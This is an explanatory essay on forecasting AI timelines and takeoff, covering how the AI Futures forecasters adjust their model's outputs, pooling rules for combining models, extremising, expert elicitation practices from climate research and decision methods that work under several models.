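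| Forecaster | Quantity | Model | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Automated coder, median | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Lifland | Automated coder, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland | Superintelligence within one year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland | Superintelligence within three years of it | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder, median | 2029 | 2030 |
| Halstead | Automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
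| Halstead | Automated coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Lifland forecast a later date for the automated coder than the model's output, mainly because the model might have unknown flaws. He had moved the 2025 model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030 for the same reason, and was glad he had. This time he made a smaller allowance because the new model was better tested. He also added some time for data shortages.

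For takeoff he adjusted in the opposite direction, forecasting a faster one than the model did. He thought correcting the model's unknown flaws would, on balance, slow its takeoff, but he gave more weight to two known omissions whose inclusion would speed it up. The model left out the hardware and economic feedback loops, and the chance that a company with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power. By January 2026 his median for the automated coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was about a year and a half earlier.

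*Kokotajlo's reasoning.* The model conflicted with Kokotajlo's own sense that the automated coder could not be more than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model. He then moved its dates a year later, partly out of caution and partly because he suspected that recent progress had been unusually fast. Companies were expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at a rate they couldn't sustain. Some private information pointed the other way. He widened the distribution at both ends, leaving a 6 per cent chance of no artificial general intelligence even by 2050.

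He trusted the model less on takeoff, because so few people had studied the subject, and shifted some probability towards faster outcomes. He also questioned the model's tendency to pair early arrival with fast takeoff. If AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated huge amounts of computing power, which could make takeoff extremely fast.

By August 2026 he had almost stopped adjusting the model's results. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, he moves its date for the automated coder only one month earlier. The group had added two more ways to estimate the capability an automated coder needs, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave him nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the parameters for all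 three and they share the rest of the model. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their views.

Halstead wrote part of his takeoff adjustment as a rule for the simulation. Each run gets a maximum takeoff length of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability, to account for the missing hardware feedback. Each run also has a 25 per cent chance of getting a minimum of six months, to account for delays that nobody has thought of. A simulated eight-year takeoff therefore has a one-in-four chance of shrinking to two years and the same chance of shrinking to five. The numbers are guesses, but anyone can rerun the model with different ones.

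Halstead's changes to the automated coder's date fit the soundness formula if we assume a 20 per cent chance that the model is seriously wrong and, in that case, a 20 per cent chance of arrival by 2030 and a 40 per cent chance by 2035. Other combinations also fit, and Halstead doesn't say that he reasoned this way. But anyone who disagrees with him can argue about those three numbers more easily than about a general feeling that 70 per cent is too confident.

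### Whether anyone can check the adjustments

Lifland defends his first adjustment by pointing out that a later model agreed with it. That is some support, but the later model can be wrong too, and the milestone hasn't been reached. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher has since moved from about 2030 to 2027, after METR examined Anthropic's internal data. If the new date is right, pushing the automated coder back to 2032 made a forecast that was already too late even later. The blogger considers the new dates a step in the right direction but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Within a year, the same habit of adding time has looked right and then wrong, although no outcome has yet tested it.

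Until 2026 the model lacked a structure for the time a company needs to retrain its AI before improved algorithms take effect, which is part of what Ord calls the generation time. Adding it made takeoff somewhat slower. This supports Lifland's belief that unknown flaws tend to make modelled takeoffs too fast, but his overall adjustment had made takeoff even faster than the model did. The hardware feedback he was allowing for may still justify that adjustment.

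Forecasters could learn more by applying the same adjustments to quantities they can measure soon. Suppose they publish raw and adjusted 80 per cent intervals for five quantities every quarter, such as revenue and benchmark scores. After two years they would have 40 results, and well-calibrated intervals should contain about 32 of them. If the raw intervals contained 24 and the adjusted ones 31, the extra width was probably justified. The results would be correlated, so they would provide less evidence than 40 independent tests, and they would provide little evidence about takeoff.

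A forecaster who adjusts every output until it matches what she already believed gains nothing from modelling. The forecasters at AI Futures don't seem to have done this. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 to 2033 in mid-2025, partly because of corrections to the old model, then to 2035 after he saw early results from the new one. Kokotajlo also gave up his shorter intuitive timeline.

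A subtler danger is that the forecasters may count the same intuition twice, because they choose many parameters by intuition and then adjust the result by intuition. Someone who expects slow progress might choose cautious parameters and then add two years for caution. One critic of the 2025 model suspected that the forecasters had tuned its technical details to fit their existing views, and Lifland replied that he had tried not to but probably had done so to some extent. A partial safeguard is to fix the parameters before seeing any dates. The forecasters tried to do this in August, though Lifland had looked at the results of a simplified model before setting some of his parameters.

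### Recording an adjustment

Epoch AI avoids the problem in another way. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* carries a statement that its outputs are not the authors' all-things-considered views. This keeps the model's result separate from anyone's opinion, but leaves readers to make the correction themselves, and most know less about the model's weaknesses than the people who built it. Publishing both figures, as AI Futures does, is more useful if the record shows how one became the other. For each adjustment it should include:

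- the model version, the raw output and the adjusted figure;
- the size of the change due to each reason, with known omissions listed separately from the allowance for unknown flaws;
- whether the reason rests on private information, which outsiders cannot check;
- what would make the forecaster withdraw the adjustment.

The last item prevents double counting. If the modellers add equations for data shortages, Lifland should remove the delay he adds by hand for those shortages. The new retraining step likewise accounts for some of the unknown delays that an earlier allowance was meant to cover.

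The record should also state what conditions the forecast assumes. In August 2026 the AI Futures forecasters noticed that they had never agreed on this. Their published notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly excluded them. They now all forecast what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Their adjusted dates may therefore have differed earlier partly because they made different assumptions about slowdowns.

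## Combining several models into one distribution

After weighting the models and allowing for missing ones, an analyst still has several distributions, but the forecast's users often want one probability for one date. A pooling rule merges the distributions into one. McAndrew and colleagues report that researchers have no agreed theory for doing this, and the choice of rule can change the answer as much as the choice of weights.

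Suppose Model A extends a benchmark trend and gives a normal distribution for a milestone's arrival, centred on 2029 with a standard deviation of 2 years. Model B includes several bottlenecks and gives a normal distribution centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 8 years. The models have equal weight, and each date means the start of that year. Model A gives an 84 per cent chance that the milestone arrives before 2031, and Model B gives 4 per cent. Three common pooling rules give combined probabilities of 44, 65 and 12 per cent.

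### Three pooling rules

*The linear pool* averages probabilities:

F(t) = w₁ · F₁(t) + w₂ · F₂(t)

Here F(t) is the probability of arrival before date t and the w's are the weights. With equal weights, probabilities of 84 and 4 per cent combine to give 44 per cent. If the models are simulated, the analyst only has to mix their runs in proportion to the weights. Pooling unequal numbers of runs changes the weights. According to *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, four models in the European COVID-19 Scenario Hub supplied 100 runs each and a fifth supplied 96, so the fifth counted for slightly less.

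*The logarithmic pool* multiplies probability densities and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

f(t) ∝ f₁(t)^w₁ × f₂(t)^w₂

The density f(t) is roughly the chance of arrival per year around date t. This rule gives a date a high density only if no model makes that date very unlikely. When the models are normal distributions, the pool is also normal, and each model's influence is proportional to its weight divided by its variance. Model A's variance is 4 and Model B's is 64, so Model A has sixteen times as much influence. The pool has a mean of 2029.9 and a standard deviation of 2.7 years, and gives a 65 per cent chance of arrival before 2031.

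*Quantile averaging* averages dates instead of probabilities:

F⁻¹(u) = w₁ · F₁⁻¹(u) + w₂ · F₂⁻¹(u)

F⁻¹(u) is the date by which the milestone has arrived with probability u. The analyst averages the models' dates at each percentile, so medians of 2029 and 2045 give a median of 2037. For normal distributions, this is the same as averaging the means and the standard deviations. The result is a normal distribution around 2037 with a standard deviation of 5 years and a 12 per cent chance of arrival before 2031.

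| Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 80 per cent | Before 2031 | After 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2029 | 2 | 2026.4 to 2031.6 | 84% | almost 0 |
| Model B | 2045 | 8 | 2034.7 to 2055.3 | 4% | 50% |
| Linear pool | 2037 | 9.9 | 2027.2 to 2051.7 | 44% | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2029.9 | 2.7 | 2026.4 to 2033.5 | 65% | almost 0 |
| Quantile average | 2037 | 5 | 2030.6 to 2043.4 | 12% | 5% |

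The logarithmic pool depends heavily on how narrow each model's distribution is. If Model A's standard deviation were 4 years instead of 2, the logarithmic pool's chance of arrival before 2031 would fall from 65 to 41 per cent, while the linear pool's would fall only from 44 to 37. This is a serious drawback for AI forecasts, because the logarithmic pool can give a model more influence when it omits more uncertainty. A model's spread usually comes from sampling its inputs, which leaves out doubts about its equations.

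The logarithmic pool's result also depends on how the analyst phrases the question. For a yes-or-no question, the pool averages the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Averaging the log-odds of 84 and 4 per cent gives 32 per cent, half the figure from the full distributions. The full version nearly eliminates the years that are most probable under Model B, because they have almost no probability under Model A. The yes-or-no version groups all the years after 2031, which together have a 16 per cent probability under Model A. Anyone who reports a logarithmic pool should therefore state which version they used.

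### Variance within and between models

The linear pool's variance has two parts, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, give as

σ² = Σ wᵢ · σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ · (μᵢ − μ)²

where μᵢ and σᵢ² are each model's mean and variance, and μ is the mean of the pool. The first part is the average variance within the models, (4 + 64) / 2 = 34. The second is the variance between them. Each mean is 8 years from 2037, so this part is 64, and the total is 98. About two thirds of the variance therefore comes from the disagreement between the models, which nobody would see by sampling the inputs of either one.

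The split also helps researchers decide what to study next. Learning which model is right would reduce the variance from 98 to 34 on average. Learning every parameter in both models exactly, but not which model is right, would reduce it only to 81 on average, assuming that each model's spread comes entirely from its parameters and that the two models' parameters are independent.

The linear pool's mean is 2037, which is not near either model's peak. Model A puts the chance of arrival after 2037 at about one in 30,000, and Model B peaks in 2045. The pool puts only 3 per cent on the two years around 2037, because most of its probability lies near 2029 or is spread out around 2045. Its median, early 2032, is also a compromise between the two models. A reader who sees only "2037" will probably imagine a forecast like the quantile average, which peaks there and puts 16 per cent on those two years.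 Giving probabilities for several dates makes this misreading much less likely.

### Choosing a rule by why the models differ

Each rule suits a different kind of disagreement. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, construct artificial situations in which a given rule gives exactly the right probability. Averaging probabilities is right when one of several cases applies and nobody knows which. In their example, a question about "Cambridge" may mean the English or the American city. If the probability of a yes is 30 per cent for one city and 80 per cent for the other, and both readings are equally likely, the overall probability of a yes is 55 per cent.

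The logarithmic pool is right when two reports are based on the same evidence, or when the log-odds in both are twice as large as they should be. It can also average samples. If 12 of 20 tasks fail in one test run and 18 of 20 fail in another, pooling the two resulting distributions for the failure rate (starting from a flat prior) gives the same distribution as 15 failures in 20 tasks.

Quantile averaging suits models that are noisy estimates of the same underlying distribution, because the analyst wants to cancel out the noise rather than preserve it as extra uncertainty.

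Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, tested the linear pool and quantile averaging on a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people. They used four models with different average transmission rates. In the most relevant version, two models assumed that immunity lasts and two that it wanes, so the models differed in structure as well as in transmission rate. Howerton and colleagues generated thousands of possible outcomes and scored both methods against them.

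The structural difference greatly affected total cases over a year. Lasting immunity limited the epidemic to 1,000 cases, whereas with waning immunity it either died out after 500 to 1,000 cases or became permanent and caused 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept both groups of outcomes, but quantile averaging moved the upper group to between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, where few of the models' simulations ended. The linear pool scored better on 84 per cent of the outcomes.

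Waning immunity hardly affected the peak number of weekly cases, because the largest peak came before immunity waned. The models' forecasts of the peak differed mainly because they assumed different transmission rates, and quantile averaging scored better on 54 per cent of outcomes. That share rose to 71 per cent when the true rate was the average of the four models' rates. The same set of models can therefore need different combination rules for different questions.

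We can infer little about AI from the percentages, because Howerton and colleagues generated the outcomes from the same family of models that made the forecasts, and takeoff modellers cannot assume that real outcomes will match their models in this way. The reasoning still applies, though, and Howerton and colleagues recommend it specifically for cases without data to test the pools. If Model A lacks a bottleneck that Model B contains, their difference is like the one about immunity, and the analyst should use the linear pool. Kokotajlo and Lifland, by contrast, put different numbers into the same AI Futures equations. If their differences are mostly noise in human judgement, averaging their quantiles is reasonable. An analyst with a larger set of models could average quantiles within each family of equations and then use a linear pool across the families.

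Other researchers view quantile averaging much more favorably. Wang and colleagues describe theoretical and empirical studies from 2013 and 2017 that found it preferable overall, partly because linear pools tend to be too wide. This is generally true even when every forecast in the pool is well calibrated, because disagreement among the forecasts' means adds to their individual spreads. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) proposes a compromise between the two rules, but also warns that quantile averaging can produce too narrow a pool when the individual forecasts are too narrow.

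Models of AI timelines and takeoff are more likely to be overconfident, and the linear pool's extra width helps correct this. But Wang and colleagues note that pooling overconfident forecasts with little diversity may leave the pool overconfident, which is a real danger when most of the models contain Jones's growth equation.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

An average that gives more weight to the more accurate forecasts is often no better than one that weights them all equally, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall for single-number forecasts. Wang and colleagues also describe a study of economic growth and unemployment forecasts in which few of the many weighting schemes tried beat the plain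 average.

The usual explanation is that analysts have to estimate the weights and do it badly. Suppose an analyst weights two models in inverse proportion to their sums of squared errors. On three forecasts, the first model misses by 1, 1 and 2 months, and the second misses by 2 months each time. The sums are 6 and 12, so the first model gets two thirds of the weight. On the fourth forecast, the first model misses by 4 months and the second by 1, so the first model's weight falls to 37 per cent. A single observation has reversed the ranking, even though the models may be equally good.

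Equal weights cannot make this kind of error. They lose some accuracy if one model is better than the others, but the loss is often small. They also hold up better when conditions change, because weights fitted to old conditions may not suit new ones. Learned weights can still work with enough data. The method that came second in M4 was trained on a huge number of other data series, then used the features of each series to weight nine models.

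AI forecasters have few resolved forecasts and none of a takeoff, so the case against estimating weights from past errors is even stronger for them. The case for ignoring experts' weights is less clear, because those weights come from judgement about the models' structure, and most of the evidence for the forecast combination puzzle concerns weights fitted to data. As a sensible precaution, forecasters can compute the forecast twice, once with equal weights and once with the experts' weights. The equal weights should go to distinct structures, not to every variant of one equation.

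### Evidence from epidemic forecasting hubs

Epidemic hubs provide the best evidence on pooling models that different teams built for the same question. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* reports that the hub's pool consistently outperformed its component models. The organisers considered linear pools and quantile averages. From the fourth round they mainly used a trimmed linear pool, which drops the highest and lowest probabilities before averaging. They chose a linear pool because they thought the teams' models represented different hypotheses about the world.

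*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* found a similar benefit in England, where the combined projections fitted the data better than the individual models throughout late 2021 and 2022. The combination did best while the epidemic was steadily growing or shrinking and worst around the peaks and troughs. This is discouraging for takeoff forecasts, which are largely about whether and when a trend will change.

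Part of the benefit of pooling follows from arithmetic. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* finds that, on a popular scoring rule, its pools never score worse than the average score of the forecasts they combine. The same is true of the linear pool in the two-model example, where forecasts of arrival before 2031 are scored by squared error (lower is better).

| | Model A | Model B | Average of the two scores | Linear pool |
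|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone arrives before 2031 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| It does not | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Whatever happens, the pool scores better than picking one of the models at random would on average. This is as true for AI as for epidemics, and it doesn't require a track record. But in both rows the pool scores worse than the better model. In a hub with hundreds of results, the better model varies from week to week, so the pool can beat every model over time. A forecast of a single takeoff has no such series, and the pool will almost certainly score worse than the best model. The hubs' success is a good reason to pool when nobody can tell which model will be best.

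Trimming may not carry over well either. In Howerton and colleagues' simulation, adding an outlying fifth model made the linear pool too wide, and trimming the pool improved the score for peak cases on 69 per cent of outcomes. But an outlier can reflect a technical error or real scientific uncertainty, and trimming removes it in either case. With five takeoff models, trimming at each date would drop two of the five probabilities, perhaps including the one from the only model with a long plateau. An analyst with so few models can instead find out why the outlier differs.

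### Pushing probabilities towards the extremes

Averaging can also be too timid. Suppose two people start at 50 per cent, and each sees a different piece of evidence that justifies moving to 80 per cent. The average is still 80, but someone who saw both pieces should go further. The odds are 4 to 1 for each, and if the evidence is independent, they multiply to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. Forecasters approximate this by *extremising*, which multiplies the average log-odds by a factor γ:

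ln(p / (1 − p)) = γ · average of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

With γ = 1, this is the yes-or-no version of the logarithmic pool, and with γ = 2 it multiplies the odds of two forecasts. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies from 2014 in which values above 1 improved scores in forecasting tournaments. Studies cited in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) found that the plain logarithmic pool also performed well. However, Wang and colleagues report a 2022 result that extremising is not always appropriate.

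The case for extremizing depends on forecasters having different information. Takeoff modellers mostly use the same public data, and some use the same equations. If two models are based on the same evidence, γ should be 1. Tournament organisers can also estimate γ from many resolved questions, which takeoff modellers don't have.

Extremising would also remove much of the disagreement that the linear pool preserves. In the two-model example, applying it with γ = 2 to the probability for every date would cut the chance of arrival after 2045 from 25 to 10 per cent, even though no new evidence had made Model B less plausible.

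A further difficulty is that the formula pushes probabilities away from 50 per cent, which makes sense only if 50 per cent was the starting point. For a different starting probability π, Tammet and colleagues give the correct rule for two independent reports as

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π) / π

Suppose two models each give a 30 per cent chance of arrival by some date. The combined probability is 16 per cent if both started from 50 per cent, because the evidence in each was then negative, but 62 per cent if both started from 10 per cent, because the evidence was then positive. Few people could say how likely an automated coder before 2031 was prior to any evidence. For AI timelines it is therefore safer not to extremise until somebody can show that the models use different evidence and that a particular γ works.

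### One milestone for all the models

These rules work only if the models forecast the same event. Howerton and colleagues warn that consistent definitions are hard to achieve across independent models. If Model A forecasts the automated coder while Model B forecasts an AI that does all AI research, part of the 16-year gap between their dates may be the time between those two events.

To compare the models, the analyst has to convert one milestone into the other. Suppose experts think the second event follows the first by an average of six years, with a standard deviation of three, regardless of when the first occurs. Adding this lag to Model A gives a mean of 2035 and a variance of 4 + 9 = 13. In the linear pool, the variance between the models falls from 64 to 25. The pooled probability of arrival before 2031 falls from 44 per cent to 9 per cent, and now refers to the later milestone.

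Converting in the other direction is easier to get wrong. If the lag does not depend on when the first event happens, Model B's variance of 64 already includes the lag's 9, which leaves 55 for the automated coder's date. An analyst who subtracts a randomly drawn lag from each of Model B's dates will get 64 + 9 = 73. It is better to change Model B so that it outputs the earlier date directly.

Takeoff models such as Davidson and Houlden's produce a length of time but no date, so the analyst can pair each run of a timeline model with a run of a takeoff model. If early arrival tends to come with a fast takeoff, or a slow one, the pairing has to reflect that. For the same reason, a linear pool should mix whole runs. If Model A pairs 2029 with a one-year takeoff and Model B pairs 2045 with a five-year one, averaging each quantity separately gives 2037 and three years, a combination that neither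 model produces. Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration can help experts choose weights, but it can't go into the pool because it has no date attached.

The models' assumptions about slowdowns, such as government intervention, have to match as well.

### Leaving room for "never"

Normal distributions imply that the milestone will certainly arrive. A model with a ceiling, like the toy model with shrinking gains, may allow for it never arriving. Suppose Model B now gives a 20 per cent chance that the milestone never arrives and spreads the other 80 per cent as before, while Model A still gives "never" no chance.

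- The linear pool gives "never" 10 per cent.
- The logarithmic pool gives it zero, because multiplying by Model A's zero eliminates it.
- Quantile averaging gives it 20 per cent, because the average of any date and an infinite wait is infinite.

In the last two results, a single model determines the outcome. The simplest remedy is to pool the probability of "never" linearly, whichever rule the analyst uses for the dates. The linear pool no longer has a finite mean, which is another reason to report the median. The median moves by only a few months. If a simulation stops in 2100, the analyst should record its unfinished runs as "not by 2100", because counting them as arrivals in 2100 would give a mean that looks meaningful but isn't.

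The pool must also drop dates that have passed. Model A gives a 16 per cent chance of arrival before 2027, and Model B gives 1 per cent. If 2027 begins without the milestone, Model B's weight should rise from 50 to 54 per cent. The linear pool's chance of arrival before 2031 then falls from 44 to 39 per cent. An analyst who removes the past dates from each model but keeps the weights equal will get 42 per cent instead. The logarithmic pool avoids this problem if its weights add up to 1, because updating the models before pooling them then gives the same result as updating the pool itself (*Composite Bayesian inference*, 2015).

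## When to keep the forecasts separate

Pooling turned Model A's 84 per cent chance of arrival before 2031 and Model B's 4 per cent into 44 per cent, a figure that neither model supports. Some specialists think the analyst should have given the decision-maker both forecasts instead of pooling them.

*When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996) addresses this question for climate research. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Best Practice Approaches for Characterizing, Communicating, and Incorporating Scientific Uncertainty* (2009), which Keith helped to write, cites his article in its advice on experts who disagree. The guide says it is often best to work out what follows from each expert's view before combining anything. Experts are not chosen as a random sample, so if nine expect AI progress to level off and one doesn't, it does not follow that continued progress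 has a 10 per cent chance. The one expert may have understood the system correctly while the other nine share a mistake.

### Interviews that kept the experts apart

In 1995, Morgan and Keith interviewed 16 leading American climate scientists and reported each scientist's answers separately. They asked for probability distributions for quantities such as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On most subjects other than this warming, the scientists disagreed more than consensus reports usually conveyed.

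These interviews usually take place in the expert's office, with reference works at hand. The interviewer first asks for the highest and lowest plausible values, then names a slightly more extreme value and asks whether the expert can explain how it might come about. If the expert can, the interviewer invites them to widen the range. The interviewer asks about the middle of the distribution only after this, to limit anchoring.

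For *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories* (2010), Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues interviewed 14 climate scientists about three scenarios. Even for a moderate scenario, the scientists' median estimates of warming between 2000 and 2050 ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 °C, and the middle halves of some distributions did not overlap. But all 14 said their main source of uncertainty was how clouds respond to warming. Pooling their distributions would have hidden both the gap between the scientists and their agreement about its likely cause.

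According to the guide, the choice of weights and pooling rule makes little difference if the experts' distributions overlap a good deal. If they barely overlap because the experts belong to different schools of thought, the guide recommends running the whole analysis once for each school. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, gives similar advice. By the guide's test, Models A and B should stay separate, since the middle 80 per cent of Model A's distribution ends in 2031 and Model B's begins in 2034.

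Separate results also show whether a disagreement between models affects a decision. Suppose a university will redesign its programming degree if the chance of arrival before 2045 is at least 30 per cent. Model A gives nearly 100 per cent and Model B gives 50, so the university can go ahead without deciding which to trust. Suppose it will also hire extra careers advisers now if the chance of arrival before 2031 is at least 30 per cent. Only Model A puts the chance that high, but the pooled forecast of 44 per cent would have supported hiring without showing this.

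### A range of probabilities

An analyst can also report a range of probabilities in place of one. The full range from 4 to 84 per cent is too wide for most purposes, but experts may be able to narrow the weights. If they agree that Model A deserves between 30 and 60 per cent of the weight, and w is that weight, the chance of arrival before 2031 is

P = 0.84w + 0.04(1 − w) = 0.04 + 0.80w

which lies between 28 and 52 per cent. Someone who would act at any probability above 20 per cent now has an answer, and so does someone who would act only above 60. For someone whose threshold is 40 per cent, the range leaves the question open.

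A critic asked the forecasters behind *AI 2027* to use imprecise probabilities, which are given as ranges. The critic argued that a modeller with no good reason to choose between a median of 40 and one of 50 should keep both numbers and everything between them. One of the forecasters agreed that they could not estimate their parameters with high precision, but valued the work for providing a fairly comprehensive framework and for explaining their beliefs more transparently than a forecast without numbers would. The critic replied that an imprecise forecast also has numbers and would be even more transparent.

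In the toy model, a forecaster who can't choose between yearly gains of 8 and 12 points would report a median wait of 5 to 7.5 years. A single median of six years would imply a preference that the forecaster doesn't have. The critic has a good point when a decision would change somewhere between those figures. But the ends of a range are judgements too, and a forecaster who can't choose between 40 and 50 may find it just as hard to say why the range stops at 50 rather than 53. The critic accepted that intuition can rule some things out, such as a median as late as 2060 for artificial general intelligence.

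The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's guide mostly advises against putting a range around a probability. A probability already expresses uncertainty, and the guide says people who add a range are often imagining a true probability that they might have missed. It makes an exception when two experts both say 30 per cent but only one knows the subject well. A range can then show that the better-informed expert's figure is less likely to change with new information. Other specialists see more use for ranges. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* lets experts give bounds on a probability, and *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists uncertainty*, by Millner, Calel and colleagues, examines the assumption that single probabilities can capture what climate scientists know.

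In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) separates ignorance from chance. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides seen so far, one with a star and two blank. One of the six sides certainly has a star, so the *Belief* in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its *Plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who is asked for a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen.

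To make a forecast, an expert divides 100 per cent among evidence for an outcome, evidence against it and ignorance. For example, the expert might assign 20 per cent to evidence that takeoff will take less than a year, 30 per cent to evidence that it will take longer, and 50 per cent to ignorance. The Belief in a fast takeoff is then 20 per cent and its Plausibility is 70 per cent.

Lohn applies this to the "Roots of Disagreement" study, where he puts the two groups' probabilities of catastrophe at 0.1 and 25 per cent. Both groups could have had the same Belief, 0.05 per cent, if the sceptics saw strong evidence against a catastrophe and the concerned group saw hardly any evidence either way. He doesn't claim that they did, since nobody asked them. The 25 per cent figure also depends heavily on how he treats ignorance. He divides the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence and leaves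 out the 99.8 per cent assigned to ignorance. Splitting that share evenly between the two outcomes would give almost 50 per cent.

Combining such answers is harder than combining probabilities. When two experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe, their joint Belief is 32 per cent if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule, if the rest is evidence against a catastrophe. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming. He recommends asking experts how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome, as well as how probable it is. The answers would help an analyst distinguish an expert whose takeoff model implies 50 per cent from one who says 50 per cent because she has no model.

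### Actions that work under every model

The third alternative is to spend less effort on the forecast and look for an action that does acceptably whichever model is right. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere developed this idea into a method called robust decision making:

1. The decision-maker lists the possible actions and says what result would be acceptable.
2. The analyst tries every action in every model, over a wide range of parameter values.
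3. The analyst looks for the conditions under which each action fails.
4. They change the action to deal with those failures and test it again.

Suppose a regulator wants AI companies to test their systems for dangerous abilities during takeoff. Takeoff lasts eight months in one model and four years in another. In both, effective compute grows 81-fold at a steady rate. A rule that requires a test every six months produces eight tests in the slow takeoff but only one in the fast one. A rule that requires a test each time effective compute triples produces four in both. In the fast takeoff, though, each of those four tests must take less than two months, so the regulator would have to prepare quicker tests in advance. The regulator can compare the rules and find this weakness without assigning a probability to either model.

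Casman, Morgan and Dowlatabadi (1999), in *Mixed Levels of Uncertainty in Complex Policy Models*, recommend using a model as a "behavioral test bed" for comparing strategies when uncertainty is too great for useful prediction or optimisation. They also propose moving to simpler models as the detailed ones lose validity. An AI forecaster might use a detailed simulation of a company until the automated coder arrives, a plain growth equation for the next few years, and after that only outer limits, such as how fast anyone could build power stations. The detailed model would still produce numbers if run to 2060, but its equations for coders and experiments would describe a kind of company that may no longer exist by then.

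Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend that governments use forecasts of artificial general intelligence to structure scenarios rather than plan around a single estimate. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because such a war is plausible, would have serious consequences and demands preparation. Early and fast AI progress meets the same conditions. Sarma and colleagues also want planners to agree in advance on observations that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems that complete multi-week software projects alone or do more than half of AI research. They would also ask forecasters how the timeline changes under different policies, because officials cannot tell from a probability alone whether their actions would change it.

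This advice suits governments, which can prepare for several futures at once. It is less helpful to someone with one career or one budget, who has to decide which scenario to neglect.

### The case for one distribution

A decision can imply weights for the models even when officials refuse to assign any. Suppose a ministry must decide whether to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that will save $5 billion if the milestone arrives before 2031 and nothing otherwise. On average, the safeguard saves more than it costs if the probability of arrival before 2031 is above 20 per cent, which by the formula above means that Model A's weight exceeds 20 per cent. A ministry that cares about average results and declines to buy the safeguard is therefore acting as if Model A's weight were below 20 per cent.

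The argument is sound, but it doesn't require a full distribution. The ministry only needs to know whether the weight is above 20 per cent, so an answer of "between 30 and 60" from the experts is enough.

Users who receive several forecasts without weights will also supply their own, often badly. Ho, Budescu and colleagues observe in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that climate researchers often publish scenarios without probabilities, and that some users then pick a few or assume all are equally likely. Ho and colleagues therefore asked experts for the probabilities. An official given five takeoff models and no guidance could likewise choose the most convenient one.

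Keeping forecasts separate can also be impractical. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models*, which is about forecasting how long patients live, accepts that analysts can sometimes report experts' distributions separately. But a larger model often needs a single distribution as an input, and separate ones multiply the number of scenarios. Five timeline models, four takeoff models and three models of the economy make 60 combinations, which is too many to expect a minister to read about.

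Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by Toby Ord, makes the most direct case for using one distribution in AI forecasting. He argues that lasting disagreement among experts is a reason to hold one broad distribution. A forecaster with a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, although they do about half the time. His own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Those forecasts have very different medians but overlap a lot.

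Ord argues against reducing the distribution to one date. He divides Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts by American presidential term, which gives 28 per cent to the present term, 35 to the next, 13 to the one after and 24 to all later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65 per cent of the probability. Uncertainty also doesn't entitle people to pick the date they like. A mayor told that a nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year can't assume it won't erupt just because experts also consider that credible. The distribution still has clear implications for some decisions. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect and sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, so a book project keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have.

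Ord and the climate researchers disagree less than they seem to. The forecasts Ord would mix overlap a lot, and according to the climate guide, how such forecasts are combined is unimportant. His forecasts are also people's final judgements, which already allow for doubts about any one model, whereas raw model outputs tend to be narrower and further apart. An analyst could therefore keep the models' results separate to show which assumptions matter, and pool the forecasters' final judgements for users who need one distribution.

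### A decision on which the methods disagree

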